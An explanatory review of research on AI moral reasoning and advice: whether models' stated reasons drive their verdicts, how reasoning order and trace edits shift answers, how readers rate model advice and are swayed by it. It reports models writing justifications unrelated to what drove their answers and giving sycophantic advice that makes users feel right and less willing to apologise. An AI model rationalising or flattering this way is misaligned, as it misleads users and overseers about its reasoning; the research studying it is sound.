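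Philosophers did no better than lay people on any task, even though the researchers had also picked the philosophers' best answers. Moral philosophers may be no better than anyone else at everyday dilemmas, or the raters may have been unable to recognise expert reasoning, in which case their preferences are also weaker evidence about the models. On average, 73% of raters sided with the majority on a given comparison. That is only moderately above the 60-odd per cent that random choices would produce, since a small group nearly always has a majority.

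MINT Lab, the research group behind the study, goes further than the experiments support when it concludes in its overview that models have learned what defensible conclusions sound like without the processes that lead people to them. Three of the six models showed no significant disadvantage in the second experiment, and the new cases differed from the old ones in more than one way. Models may have seen the published cases in training, so they could have done better on those because of memory rather than the helpful wording. Researchers could test the effect of wording separately by writing new cases in two versions, one that points out the moral features and one that makes them hard to spot, and giving both to current models.

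Even so, the reversal is a good reason to doubt that a high score on a tidy dilemma, whether in MoReBench or in Zhu and Lazar's results, predicts good advice on an untidy one. Zhu and Lazar accept this limit. (Lazar also co-wrote the study with the buried facts.) Suppose a woman asks whether to lend her brother money again, and mentions in passing that their mother, who lives with him, has stopped opening her post. The mother's situation may matter more than the loan, but a criterion about weighing generosity against prudence would not test whether a model notices it.

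## Whether the reasons a model gives are the ones behind its answer

Suppose a chat model advises the woman not to lend her brother money, saying that he has not repaid earlier loans. If the unpaid loans led to this advice, she can correct the model by telling it that he has since paid her back. But the model may have been likely to advise against lending whatever the brother had done, and then written an explanation to fit, in which case her correction might change nothing. The explanation could be identical in both cases, because post-training rewards replies that raters like, and raters can't see what produced them.

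People rationalise too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people a story in which a brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Many called it wrong and gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as the risk of a deformed child. When an interviewer pointed this out, they often dropped the reason but still called it wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, with the reasons coming later. Critics have replied that people may not have believed the siblings would come to no harm, in which case their reasons were sincere.

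There is good reason to suspect that models do something similar. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of the problem. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can write fluent justifications that don't match what drove the answer, and Chen and colleagues reported the same in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Huang found that a model's verdict can depend partly on which option came first, and a model is unlikely to give that as its reason.

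*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning in 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same factual question under two conditions. The two texts had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.14 for texts about different questions. Pairs that reached the same answer were only slightly more similar. A similarity score can miss one decisive sentence, and two careful people may list the same considerations but weigh them differently. Still, if a model's reasoning reads almost the same whichever answer it gives, the reasoning is poor evidence of why it gave that answer.

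### The same dilemma, explained before and after the choice

If a model writes its reasons before it chooses, the choice depends partly on that text. An explanation written afterward can't have influenced the choice. It may still correctly describe what caused the choice, just as a person can truthfully explain yesterday's decision.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the two orders in dozens of models. They wrote 640 self-driving car dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine, each with two groups of one to five people who varied in sex, age, social status and fitness. From about 100 replies, they listed 16 reasons that models commonly gave. They classed eight as consequentialist, including saving more lives, saving people with longer to live and saving people with more dependents. They classed the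 other eight as deontological, including treating everyone as equal, choosing at random, protecting the vulnerable and following the law.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the reasons in each reply and ranked them by relevance. The researchers then scored the balance:

gap = (C − D) ÷ (C + D + O)

C, D and O are the weighted counts of consequentialist, deontological and other reasons. The top-ranked reason counts as 1, the next as 1/2, the next as 1/3, and so on. A reply that appeals first to equality (deontological) and second to years of life (consequentialist) would score (0.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or about −0.33. The score is 1 if every reason is consequentialist and −1 if every reason is deontological.

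One case sets two homeless people against two executives. A model that had to reason before answering wrote that nothing justified preferring either pair and that a coin flip would be best. Because it couldn't flip a coin, it chose the homeless people, reasoning that they might lack the resources to recover from an injury. All four labels on this reply are deontological, so it scores −1.

If the model has to choose first, it might pick the executives and then explain that many employees and relatives depend on them. This reply is invented but typical of its kind, and it would score 1. The model could hardly appeal to a coin flip after naming a pair, because it would then have to find some difference that favoured its choice.

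The real reply also shows that reasons written before the answer aren't necessarily good ones. The car kills one pair and spares the other, so the survivors have no injury to recover from. The model's reason seems to have been given to break the tie, and it doesn't fit the case.

Across all the models, the average gap was 0.05 when they reasoned first and 0.23 when they chose first, so explanations written after the choice were more consequentialist. This difference appeared for all four traits. The 0.05 average is close to an even balance and leans very slightly consequentialist, although Samway and colleagues also claim that reasoning before the choice favours deontological reasons. Only the cases about sex and social status leaned deontological, at −0.14 and −0.04.

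The order also changed the choices. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they chose first. Saving the larger group more often should have led models to appeal more to the number of lives, so the change in choices probably doesn't explain why their reasons became more deontological. The way the reasons were classified may explain part of the shift. Samway and colleagues count appeals to treating everyone as equal as deontological, but the utilitarian argument for saving five people rather than one also assumes that each life counts equally. Models that made such appeals more often also saved the larger group more often.

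The comparison has other weaknesses. Models told to decide first and then write a "Scratchpad" still tended to write the scratchpad first, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in that condition. The two conditions therefore differed in wording as well as order. The researchers also checked the labels against human ones only for replies in which the model had reasoned first.

The shift does show that a model's stated reasons depend on when someone asks for them. This fits Madur's finding that reasoning mode changes the theory a model names more often than it changes the verdict. It is still unclear whether either set of reasons produced the choice. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that chooses first relies on associations from its training and then justifies the result. They found that reasons given before the choice better predicted how often a model saved the larger group,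 which they take as a sign that those reasons are more faithful. But this correlation across models could arise if models that favour larger groups also tend to mention numbers, even if their written reasons don't affect their choices.

Longer reasoning does not always make the reasons more deontological. The researchers paired each of six models trained to reason at length with a similar ordinary model that reasoned before choosing. In five of the six pairs, the reasoning model gave more consequentialist reasons, though the difference was tiny in one of them.

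### Changing the reasoning to see whether the verdict moves

A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. *MoReBench* does this for 30 of its dilemmas, using the experts' arguments for opposing conclusions. The researchers recorded what a model chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced its reasoning trace with an expert's argument for the action it had chosen in one condition, and for the opposite action in the other.

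An opposing argument changed between 81% and 92% of choices, depending on the model. An agreeing argument changed fewer than 10%, so the disruption of inserting someone else's text can't account for the result. (The paper is unclear about one of the three models, which was a Qwen model according to the description and GPT-5-mini according to the table.)

Chiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are probably faithful in moral cases. Their result makes it hard to believe that the trace has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that a model's own trace contains its real reasons. The experts were told to give a clear recommendation, so the model may have copied the recommendation and ignored the argument for it.

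*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises this problem for models that navigate from images. The researchers changed "turn left" to "turn right" in a trace and left the rest, including the description of the scene, unchanged. A moral version could reverse only the final recommendation in the experts' arguments. If that reversed the model's choice, the supporting reasons would have little effect on the choice. An argument that changed the choice even with its recommendation deleted would be much better evidence that the model was using the reasons.

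The choice of cases also matters, because all 30 dilemmas lacked a clear answer and a model may have had only a weak preference to overcome. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes swapping reasoning between unrelated, non-moral decisions by AI agents. The swapped reasoning substantially affected what an agent would do, but had less effect once the agent strongly preferred an action. So an argument that changes a model's mind about an exhausted teacher's job might not change its verdict on the switch case.

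Inserting text also tests a situation the model might never have reached by itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, recommend resampling instead. A researcher keeps the model's own trace up to a chosen sentence, has the model write the rest many times, and counts the choices that follow. The researcher then estimates the sentence's effect by comparing continuations that contain it with ones in which the model wrote something else. In their decision-making tasks, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. The edits in *MoReBench* had very large effects, perhaps because they replaced the whole trace with a complete argument.

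The same research found that hints could affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Their influence built up gradually over the trace and persisted even when the researchers removed the hint. In a moral case, a person's wealth might affect which considerations a model lists without the model ever mentioning wealth, so someone checking the trace for bias would not find it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a related problem, in which text planted in a trace can change the output without the model acknowledging it.

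Researchers can also change the dilemma instead of the trace. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In the case of the homeless people and the executives, the new version would give both pairs the same access to medical care. If the model still chose the homeless people, access to care probably didn't decide its original answer, though the model might have had a second reason that was enough by itself.

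If a model's stated reason is behind its verdict, changing the detail that reason relies on should change the verdict across repeated samples, while changing details the model called irrelevant should not. The opposite pattern would be good evidence of rationalisation. A single changed answer would be weak evidence, because verdicts on close cases vary anyway.

### Inside a small model

A network's internal activity is evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity in a model with 8 billion parameters as it answered 54 questions. Of these, 31 were trolley problems with five lives against one. Fifteen of the trolley problems varied how the agent could divert the trolley, for example by lever, bribery or military order, and the other sixteen varied who the people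 were. The remaining questions were 17 classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself, and six role-playing scenarios.

The researchers used Transluce, a platform with AI-written descriptions of what each neuron, or internal unit, responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a list that included "moral", "fairness", "harm" and "safety", but excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense. They then ranked neurons by how active each was compared with its own usual extremes.

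About 5% of the listed neurons were related to ethics in every group of questions. The highest-ranked of these was typically third on the list for the trolley problems, and ninth both for the dilemmas and policy questions and for the role-play. Neurons related to vocabulary from the setting were also prominent. When Transluce grouped neurons with similar descriptions, sports was the largest group for a trolley problem about rival fans, and religion was the second largest for one about people who share the user's faith.

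Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question selects a frame, such as transport, medicine or religion, and that the model produces its answer within that frame. They present this as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that neurons associated with trains may rank high simply because the question mentions a trolley. Ethics could still play a large part even if only a small share of the neurons are ethics-related, because a neuron that responds to medical terms could carry the information needed to resolve a medical dilemma.

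The design also can't separate reasoning from rationalisation, because Transluce pools activity from the question and the model's reply. An ethics-related neuron could be active because the model was working out a verdict or because it was writing a moral explanation. The researchers had only one usable reply per question, and the neuron rankings came from a different run from the verdicts. Relabelling a single neuron would change the ranking results. The study is exploratory, and nobody knows whether the patterns would appear in the much larger models that most people use.

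Above all, the researchers only observed the activity, and finding out what it does requires changing it. They report that *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in several model families by locating directions in the internal activity that correspond to basic moral concerns and pushing the activity along them, which changed the models' outputs. This shows that such directions can affect an answer, but not that the model relies on them without this intervention.

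Suppose a model forbids pushing the man off the footbridge and explains that this would wrongly use him as a means. To test whether that reason influenced the answer, a researcher would need to find the activity in the model that represents his being used as a means, before the model starts to write, and suppress it. If the model then permitted pushing him, and suppressing unrelated activity to the same degree didn't have this effect, that would be strong evidence that the stated reason influenced the answer. If the model still forbade pushing him and gave the same explanation, the explanation would look like a rationalisation, provided that the suppression had worked and the model didn't represent the same fact elsewhere.

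### Whether models judge by the principles they profess

A user who can't see a model's trace or internal activity can still check whether its judgements fit the principles it endorses. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues compared models' answers to a questionnaire about general moral values with their judgements of specific situations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites their finding of "moral hypocrisy", meaning a gap between the two. Hypocrisy is a strong word for this gap, since a person who rates loyalty as very important can still judge a particular act of disloyalty mildly because the act was trivial or the loyalty undeserved.

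Kasat and colleagues checked whether the reasons in a reply matched the action in the same reply. They gave six dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and had a language model place each reply on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. About 86% of replies were at the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. For most models the reasons and actions broadly matched, but some, such as GPT-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, often combined reasoning from the top stages with an action that the researchers associated with stages 3 and 4.

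The researchers call this mismatch moral decoupling and treat it as a failure of logic. However, Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, not the choice. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz can steal a drug to save his dying wife, and a person at any stage can argue for or against stealing it. An action therefore has no stage that the reasons could contradict. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning at the top stages resembles what developers train chat models to produce, so high scores may reflect a shared vocabulary.

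A different kind of inconsistency appears when a model makes a choice repeatedly and sees the results. In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) adapted an experiment in which people could spend money to weaken the electric shocks given to someone else. They tested 11 mostly older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in text only, so nobody received a shock. The model answered once in two versions and decided how much to spend over a series of trials in three others. In the last of these, it also read a description of how the other person's hand moved after each shock.

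When asked once, nearly every model gave up all the money. With repeated trials, the average amount kept rose from about 50 pence to more than £7, then fell to £4.86 when the model could read descriptions of the hand. GPT-4o kept nothing in either single-answer version. It kept exactly £10 on every run of one repeated version, and an average of £3.19 once it had the descriptions. Two Qwen models kept nothing in any version.

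People in the original experiment also kept more when they decided repeatedly. But they kept the most when the shocks were real, whereas the models kept the least when they read about the effects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may be reacting to words associated with harm. That is possible, though a considerate person would also respond to evidence of someone's pain.

The drop in generosity is harder to interpret because the wording changed along with the format. The single-answer versions asked "What would you choose to do?", which invites a statement of principle, while the repeated ones asked how much the model would spend on this trial, which invites a compromise. The study also never asked the models for a general principle, so it tests whether their choices are stable, not whether they follow a rule they have endorsed. To test the latter, researchers could first ask a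 model how much of its own money it should give up to spare a stranger pain, then ask for an amount in both the single and repeated versions.

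## How people rate models' moral advice and how it changes their judgement

Most people who take a dilemma to a chat model judge the reply by whether it seems right, without inspecting the reasoning trace or asking the question again in different words. Psychologists have studied what readers think of such replies, often without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one, and whether the replies change their minds.

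### Blind comparisons

A machine passes a Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. It could fail by giving noticeably better answers, so Allen and colleagues proposed a comparative version for morality. Judges say whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if its answers do at least as well as the person's.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test with GPT-4 and a representative sample of 286 US adults. Everyone read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Half the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4 and the other from a student on an introductory philosophy course. The researchers chose the best answers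 from 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempt at each passage.

Participants compared each pair on ten qualities. Subtracting the students' wins from GPT-4's gives a score from −10 to 10 for each quality. The median score was 3 for intelligence, 2 for rationality and for agreement, and 1 for trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. GPT-4 and the students did not differ significantly on compassion, emotionality or bias.

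The overall preference for GPT-4 had an effect size of 0.64, which counts as large, but this statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, and the preference itself was modest. The median overall score was 1.4, equivalent to preferring GPT-4 on 5.7 pairs out of ten and the student on 4.3.

Only seven participants guessed unprompted that some passages came from an AI. Once the researchers revealed this, participants identified GPT-4's passage between 58% and 82% of the time, depending on the pair. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the ordinary one. The comparative test was fairly easy to pass, though, because it compared GPT-4 with undergraduates who wrote a few sentences and included questions few people need advice on, such as whether armed robbery is wrong.

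In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The technology news site The Decoder reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. In a separate study, people also rated a GPT model's explanations slightly higher than those of ordinary participants. The preprint claimed that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. Scientific American quotes that claim alongside a warning from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to be skeptical of such research, given how hard the column's questions are.

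Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training. They used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one sample of Appiah's writing so that its advice would sound more like his. Their raters were 100 people from an online panel, 69 business students and 17 ethics experts, including clergy and academics.

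When these raters scored one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, which is not a significant difference. When they had to choose between two pieces, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time (60% for the online panel, 51% for the business students and 56% for the experts). Only eleven experts made these choices, so the true rate at which experts prefer GPT-4's advice could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. There is therefore decent evidence that lay readers find GPT-4's advice as useful as a good columnist's, but very little evidence about what experts think.

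### What a rating measures

A high rating shows that readers find a reply sensible, useful or well put. This has some value, since people are unlikely to act on advice that seems useless to them. But the raters had no set of correct answers to Appiah's dilemmas, so their approval can't show that the advice was right. They were also reading about other people's problems and wouldn't be affected if the advice was followed.

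Style and length may account for some of the approval. GPT-4's passages in Aharoni's study averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers told GPT-4 to be brief. In the robbery pair, the student wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both explanations are based on harm to an innocent person, but GPT-4's sounds more like an ethics textbook. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study, makes this objection in its title. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their raters also judged the substance and the writing together. To separate the two, researchers could have an editor rewrite both answers in the same voice and at the same length before anyone rates them.

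Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that style played a less direct role. They showed 153 people how humans and two GPT-3.5 models had answered dilemmas. Length, typos and words like "I" affected whether readers thought a human or an AI had written an answer, but didn't in themselves predict whether readers agreed with it. Readers agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them.

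On cases like the footbridge, readers agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, but the difference was significant only for the newer model. That model was also less willing than the human respondents to sacrifice one person for several in such cases. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement with the verdict and justification together, so readers may simply have preferred the answer "don't push".

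Meincke and colleagues measured the effect of naming the source in a larger experiment with 642 people. One group, asked before seeing any advice, wanted it from an AI in 27% of dilemmas. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources named and preferred the AI's in 47%, and a third group, which read them without names, preferred it in 54%. The jump from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the first group was asked whose advice they would like to receive and the second was asked which piece was more useful. The 7-point gap between named and unnamed advice is easier to interpret, and it is fairly small.

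Against the trend, people liked the AI less after reading its advice on four of the twenty dilemmas. In these four, Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Readers may therefore rate a model lower for hedging, at least on less emotional questions such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear.

### Contradictory advice about the trolley

Advice can also change people's moral judgement, whether or not it is sound. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in various ways, and some answers contained arguments for the sacrifice while others contained arguments against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each participant,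 together with either the switch or the footbridge case. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

In both the switch and footbridge dilemmas, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who had read an argument against it. In the footbridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the advice seemed to have somewhat less effect when it was attributed to ChatGPT, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

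Most participants (80%) said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Most of them could be right, because the advice may have changed only a minority of judgements. But the judgements they said they would have made without it still differed depending on which advice they had read, which is better evidence that people underestimate its influence. Fewer participants (67%) thought that the others would have judged the same way without advice.

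The analysis covers 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers had planned to keep only those who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. People who remember advice have probably read it more carefully, so the effect on a typical reader may be smaller. Every participant received advice either for or against the sacrifice, so we can't tell whether one kind of advice changed people's judgement or both did.

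Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement. "Corrupts" seems too strong for the switch case, where philosophers defend both answers and nobody can show that the participants' judgements got worse. The problem is instead that the advice was arbitrary. Two people who began with the same view could end up on opposite sides because ChatGPT happened to give them different answers.

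Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended the work in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, and it also affected some non-moral decisions. It had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions. People who especially feared making wrong decisions were more easily influenced, but trust in AI made no difference.

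### Do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

People defer to an adviser when they change their minds only because the adviser said so. Many philosophers are uneasy about deference on moral questions, partly because it does nothing for a person's own understanding. Someone who changes her mind because the adviser pointed out a good reason has learned something she can use next time.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested which happens with chat models in three UK experiments, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. The experiments used everyday dilemmas and advice from GPT-4o. In one dilemma, you have promised to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200, then discover you could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

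In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of either selfish or altruistic advice, supposedly from ChatGPT or from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but attributing the advice to him made no detectable difference to their answers.

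In the second experiment, 490 people could question a chatbot called AdviceAI before it advised them on the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless replies. It told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project, to try daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. People rated this version far lower than the sensible one. But when the two versions then gave the same selfish advice, each shifted people's judgements by about 18 points.

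For the third, the researchers varied the support AdviceAI gave for selling the laptop or car for more money. The 663 participants read good reasons, a neutral restatement of the situation, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved judgements 7 points towards selfishness, while absurd reasons moved them 7 points the other way. Good reasons did not do significantly better than no reasons, but the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

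Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". The laptop case is a poor test of this, because the main reason to sell for $300 is that $300 is more than $200, and people who read the recommendation without an explanation could easily supply that reason themselves. A stronger test would use a dilemma whose deciding consideration is easy to miss, and compare advice that mentions it with advice that doesn't.

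The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. In the first experiment, advice that people thought came from ChatGPT had a significant effect on only three of the six dilemmas. The researchers chose the laptop and car dilemmas for the later experiments because advice had worked on them in the first. The same selfish advice, with the same good reasons, then moved people 18 points in one experiment and about 10 in the next.

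In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel's team found a similar result using a sacrificial dilemma and advice from an older ChatGPT. Adding a short argument to the recommendation didn't make it more persuasive. None of these experiments used a model newer than GPT-4o, and newer models may well have more influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint, AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

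### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic advice is both influential and popular. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on its effects, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which strangers on Reddit had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the strangers. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model either to affirm users about as often as commercial chat models do, or to affirm them less.

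All the answers were on scales from 1 to 7:

| Difference made by sycophantic advice | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects.

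Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. This raises a doubt about the blind comparisons, because people can rate advice higher for telling them they were right. The raters of Appiah's column weren't judging advice about their own disputes, so flattery can't explain their ratings in the same way. But when people ask about their own lives, their high opinion of the advice is weak evidence of its quality.

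Both experiments compared two kinds of advice and had no group that received none, so some of the difference may come from the less sycophantic model making people doubt themselves. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was at fault in each conflict, and some participants may have been right to feel wronged. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after the advice, not whether they later apologised.

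### Is the influence a benefit or a risk?

The same results can support a hopeful reading. Chat models usually mention most of the considerations a philosopher would want to see, so people who listen to them might overlook fewer of these. The altruistic advice in Landes's second experiment moved people towards keeping their word. Cheng's less sycophantic model left people more willing to make peace than the flattering one did. Human advisers influence people too, and we don't usually object when a friend's good advice works.

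This reading depends on people being able to tell good advice from bad, which the experiments suggest they can do only roughly. Participants rejected the sentient laptops, but they did not discount advice from a chatbot that had just recommended potted plants, and arguments for and against the same sacrifice each persuaded some people. In Landes's first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice 79. In the second, the selfish advice moved people further than the altruistic advice did. They had more room to move in that direction because most started on the altruistic side, but thinking poorly of the advice did not stop it from influencing them.

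Sycophancy is probably a more serious risk than sensitivity to a question's wording. Sensitivity to wording gives some users worse advice than others, but the errors don't all go in the same direction. Sycophantic advice pushes everyone towards thinking they were right, including both parties to the same argument, and makes them less likely to apologise.

People seem to act on models' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These reports don't show whether the advice helped. It is unclear how long changes in moral judgement last, because the experiments on moral advice measured them immediately. Landes and colleagues mention a study in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction had not changed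 significantly two months later, but in those conversations ChatGPT could appeal to facts that anyone can check.

Krügel and colleagues suggest teaching users to ask a chatbot for arguments on the other side. This would at least show someone considering a trolley problem that the chatbot can argue either way. Researchers could test whether it also helps with real decisions by asking participants a few weeks later what they did, whether they still think it was right, and how they would explain it to a relative.

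## What models do with moral questions in real conversations and requested tasks

Researchers chose the dilemmas in most of the experiments described so far. Records of ordinary use show which moral questions people bring to chat models on their own, and tests written as work requests show what models do when a task involves a moral problem.

### How often people ask for moral advice

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that in about 6% of a random sample of one million conversations, users wanted a view on what to do next, not just information. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, the most common subjects were health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* lists no "moral"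 category. A question about whether to leave a sick partner would presumably count under relationships, so the 6% includes an unknown number of moral questions.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a smaller study that tried to count them in 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Of these requests, 92 (0.9%) sought advice, and 23 of those, or about one in 435 of all requests, involved a conflict between values. The researchers call this a conservative estimate because they ignored conflicts that came up later in a conversation or during another task. But the estimate is generous in another respect, because a choice between a secure job and an exciting one can count as a conflict of values without being a moral dilemma.

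The two studies cover different products and define advice differently, which may explain much of the gap between 0.9% and 6%. If a quarter of the guidance conversations in Anthropic's sample also involved a conflict of values, that would be about 15,000 conversations, a small share of use but still a lot of people. The questions are rarely about trolleys. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) searched WildChat for ethical questions about guilt, forgiveness, honesty, obligations and family conflict.

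### The values in Claude's replies

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model responds. It defines a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to influence a reply. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used a language model to remove those that were mainly factual, which left 308,210.

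Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named the values that Claude's replies stated or implied. For example, if a user complained that her job didn't match her role, it might label a suggestion to reshape the role "personal agency" and a suggestion to treat the mismatch as a chance to learn "professional growth". The researchers recorded users' values only when users stated them outright.

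"Values in the Wild" identified 3,307 distinct values that Claude expressed in conversations, but most of them are not moral principles. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Practical values and values concerned with knowledge and accuracy made up more than half of all mentions.

Moral values appeared more in particular contexts. "Healthy boundaries" was characteristic of relationship advice, and "human agency" of discussions about the ethics of technology. To find such links, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would do so by chance:

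r = (O − E) ÷ √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

O is the number of conversations with both the task and the value, E is the number expected by chance, and p and q are the shares of all conversations with the task and with the value. For example, if 2,000 of 100,000 conversations are about relationships and 1,000 contain "healthy boundaries", we would expect 20 to be in both groups by chance. If 60 are, r is about 9, well above the researchers' threshold of 4.33. But only 3% of the relationship conversations would contain the value, so a strong link doesn't mean that Claude usually talks about boundaries.

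The researchers also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. They present the results as percentages of the conversations in which users expressed values, but the percentages add up to 64.3%, which is the share of all subjective conversations in which users did so. The right-hand column below adjusts for this.

| Response to the user's values | All subjective conversations | Conversations where the user expressed values |
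|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Claude strongly resisted users in about 9,200 conversations. It tended to do so when they sought harmful or explicit material and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". We can learn little from these cases about how Claude handles a dilemma, in which the user typically cares about two decent things.

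Reframing, where Claude acknowledged a concern but suggested another way to look at it, is closer to moral advice. It was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. In these conversations, users often talked about honesty or self-improvement, and Claude brought in values such as emotional validation.

Support is harder to interpret. In 20.1% of the supportive conversations where the user displayed a value, the model displayed it too, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is responsiveness or sycophancy. Anthropic's newer study looked for sycophancy directly. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The relationship figure is more worrying for moral advice because the other person usually isn't there to object.

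A developer that studies its own product with its own model has a conflict of interest, and the model may also bias the results. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, which its training emphasises and which was the value it found most often. They also argue that Claude may be better than another model at recognising the principles behind its replies. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the extracted values accurate, but checking the labels Claude produced is a poor way to find values it missed.

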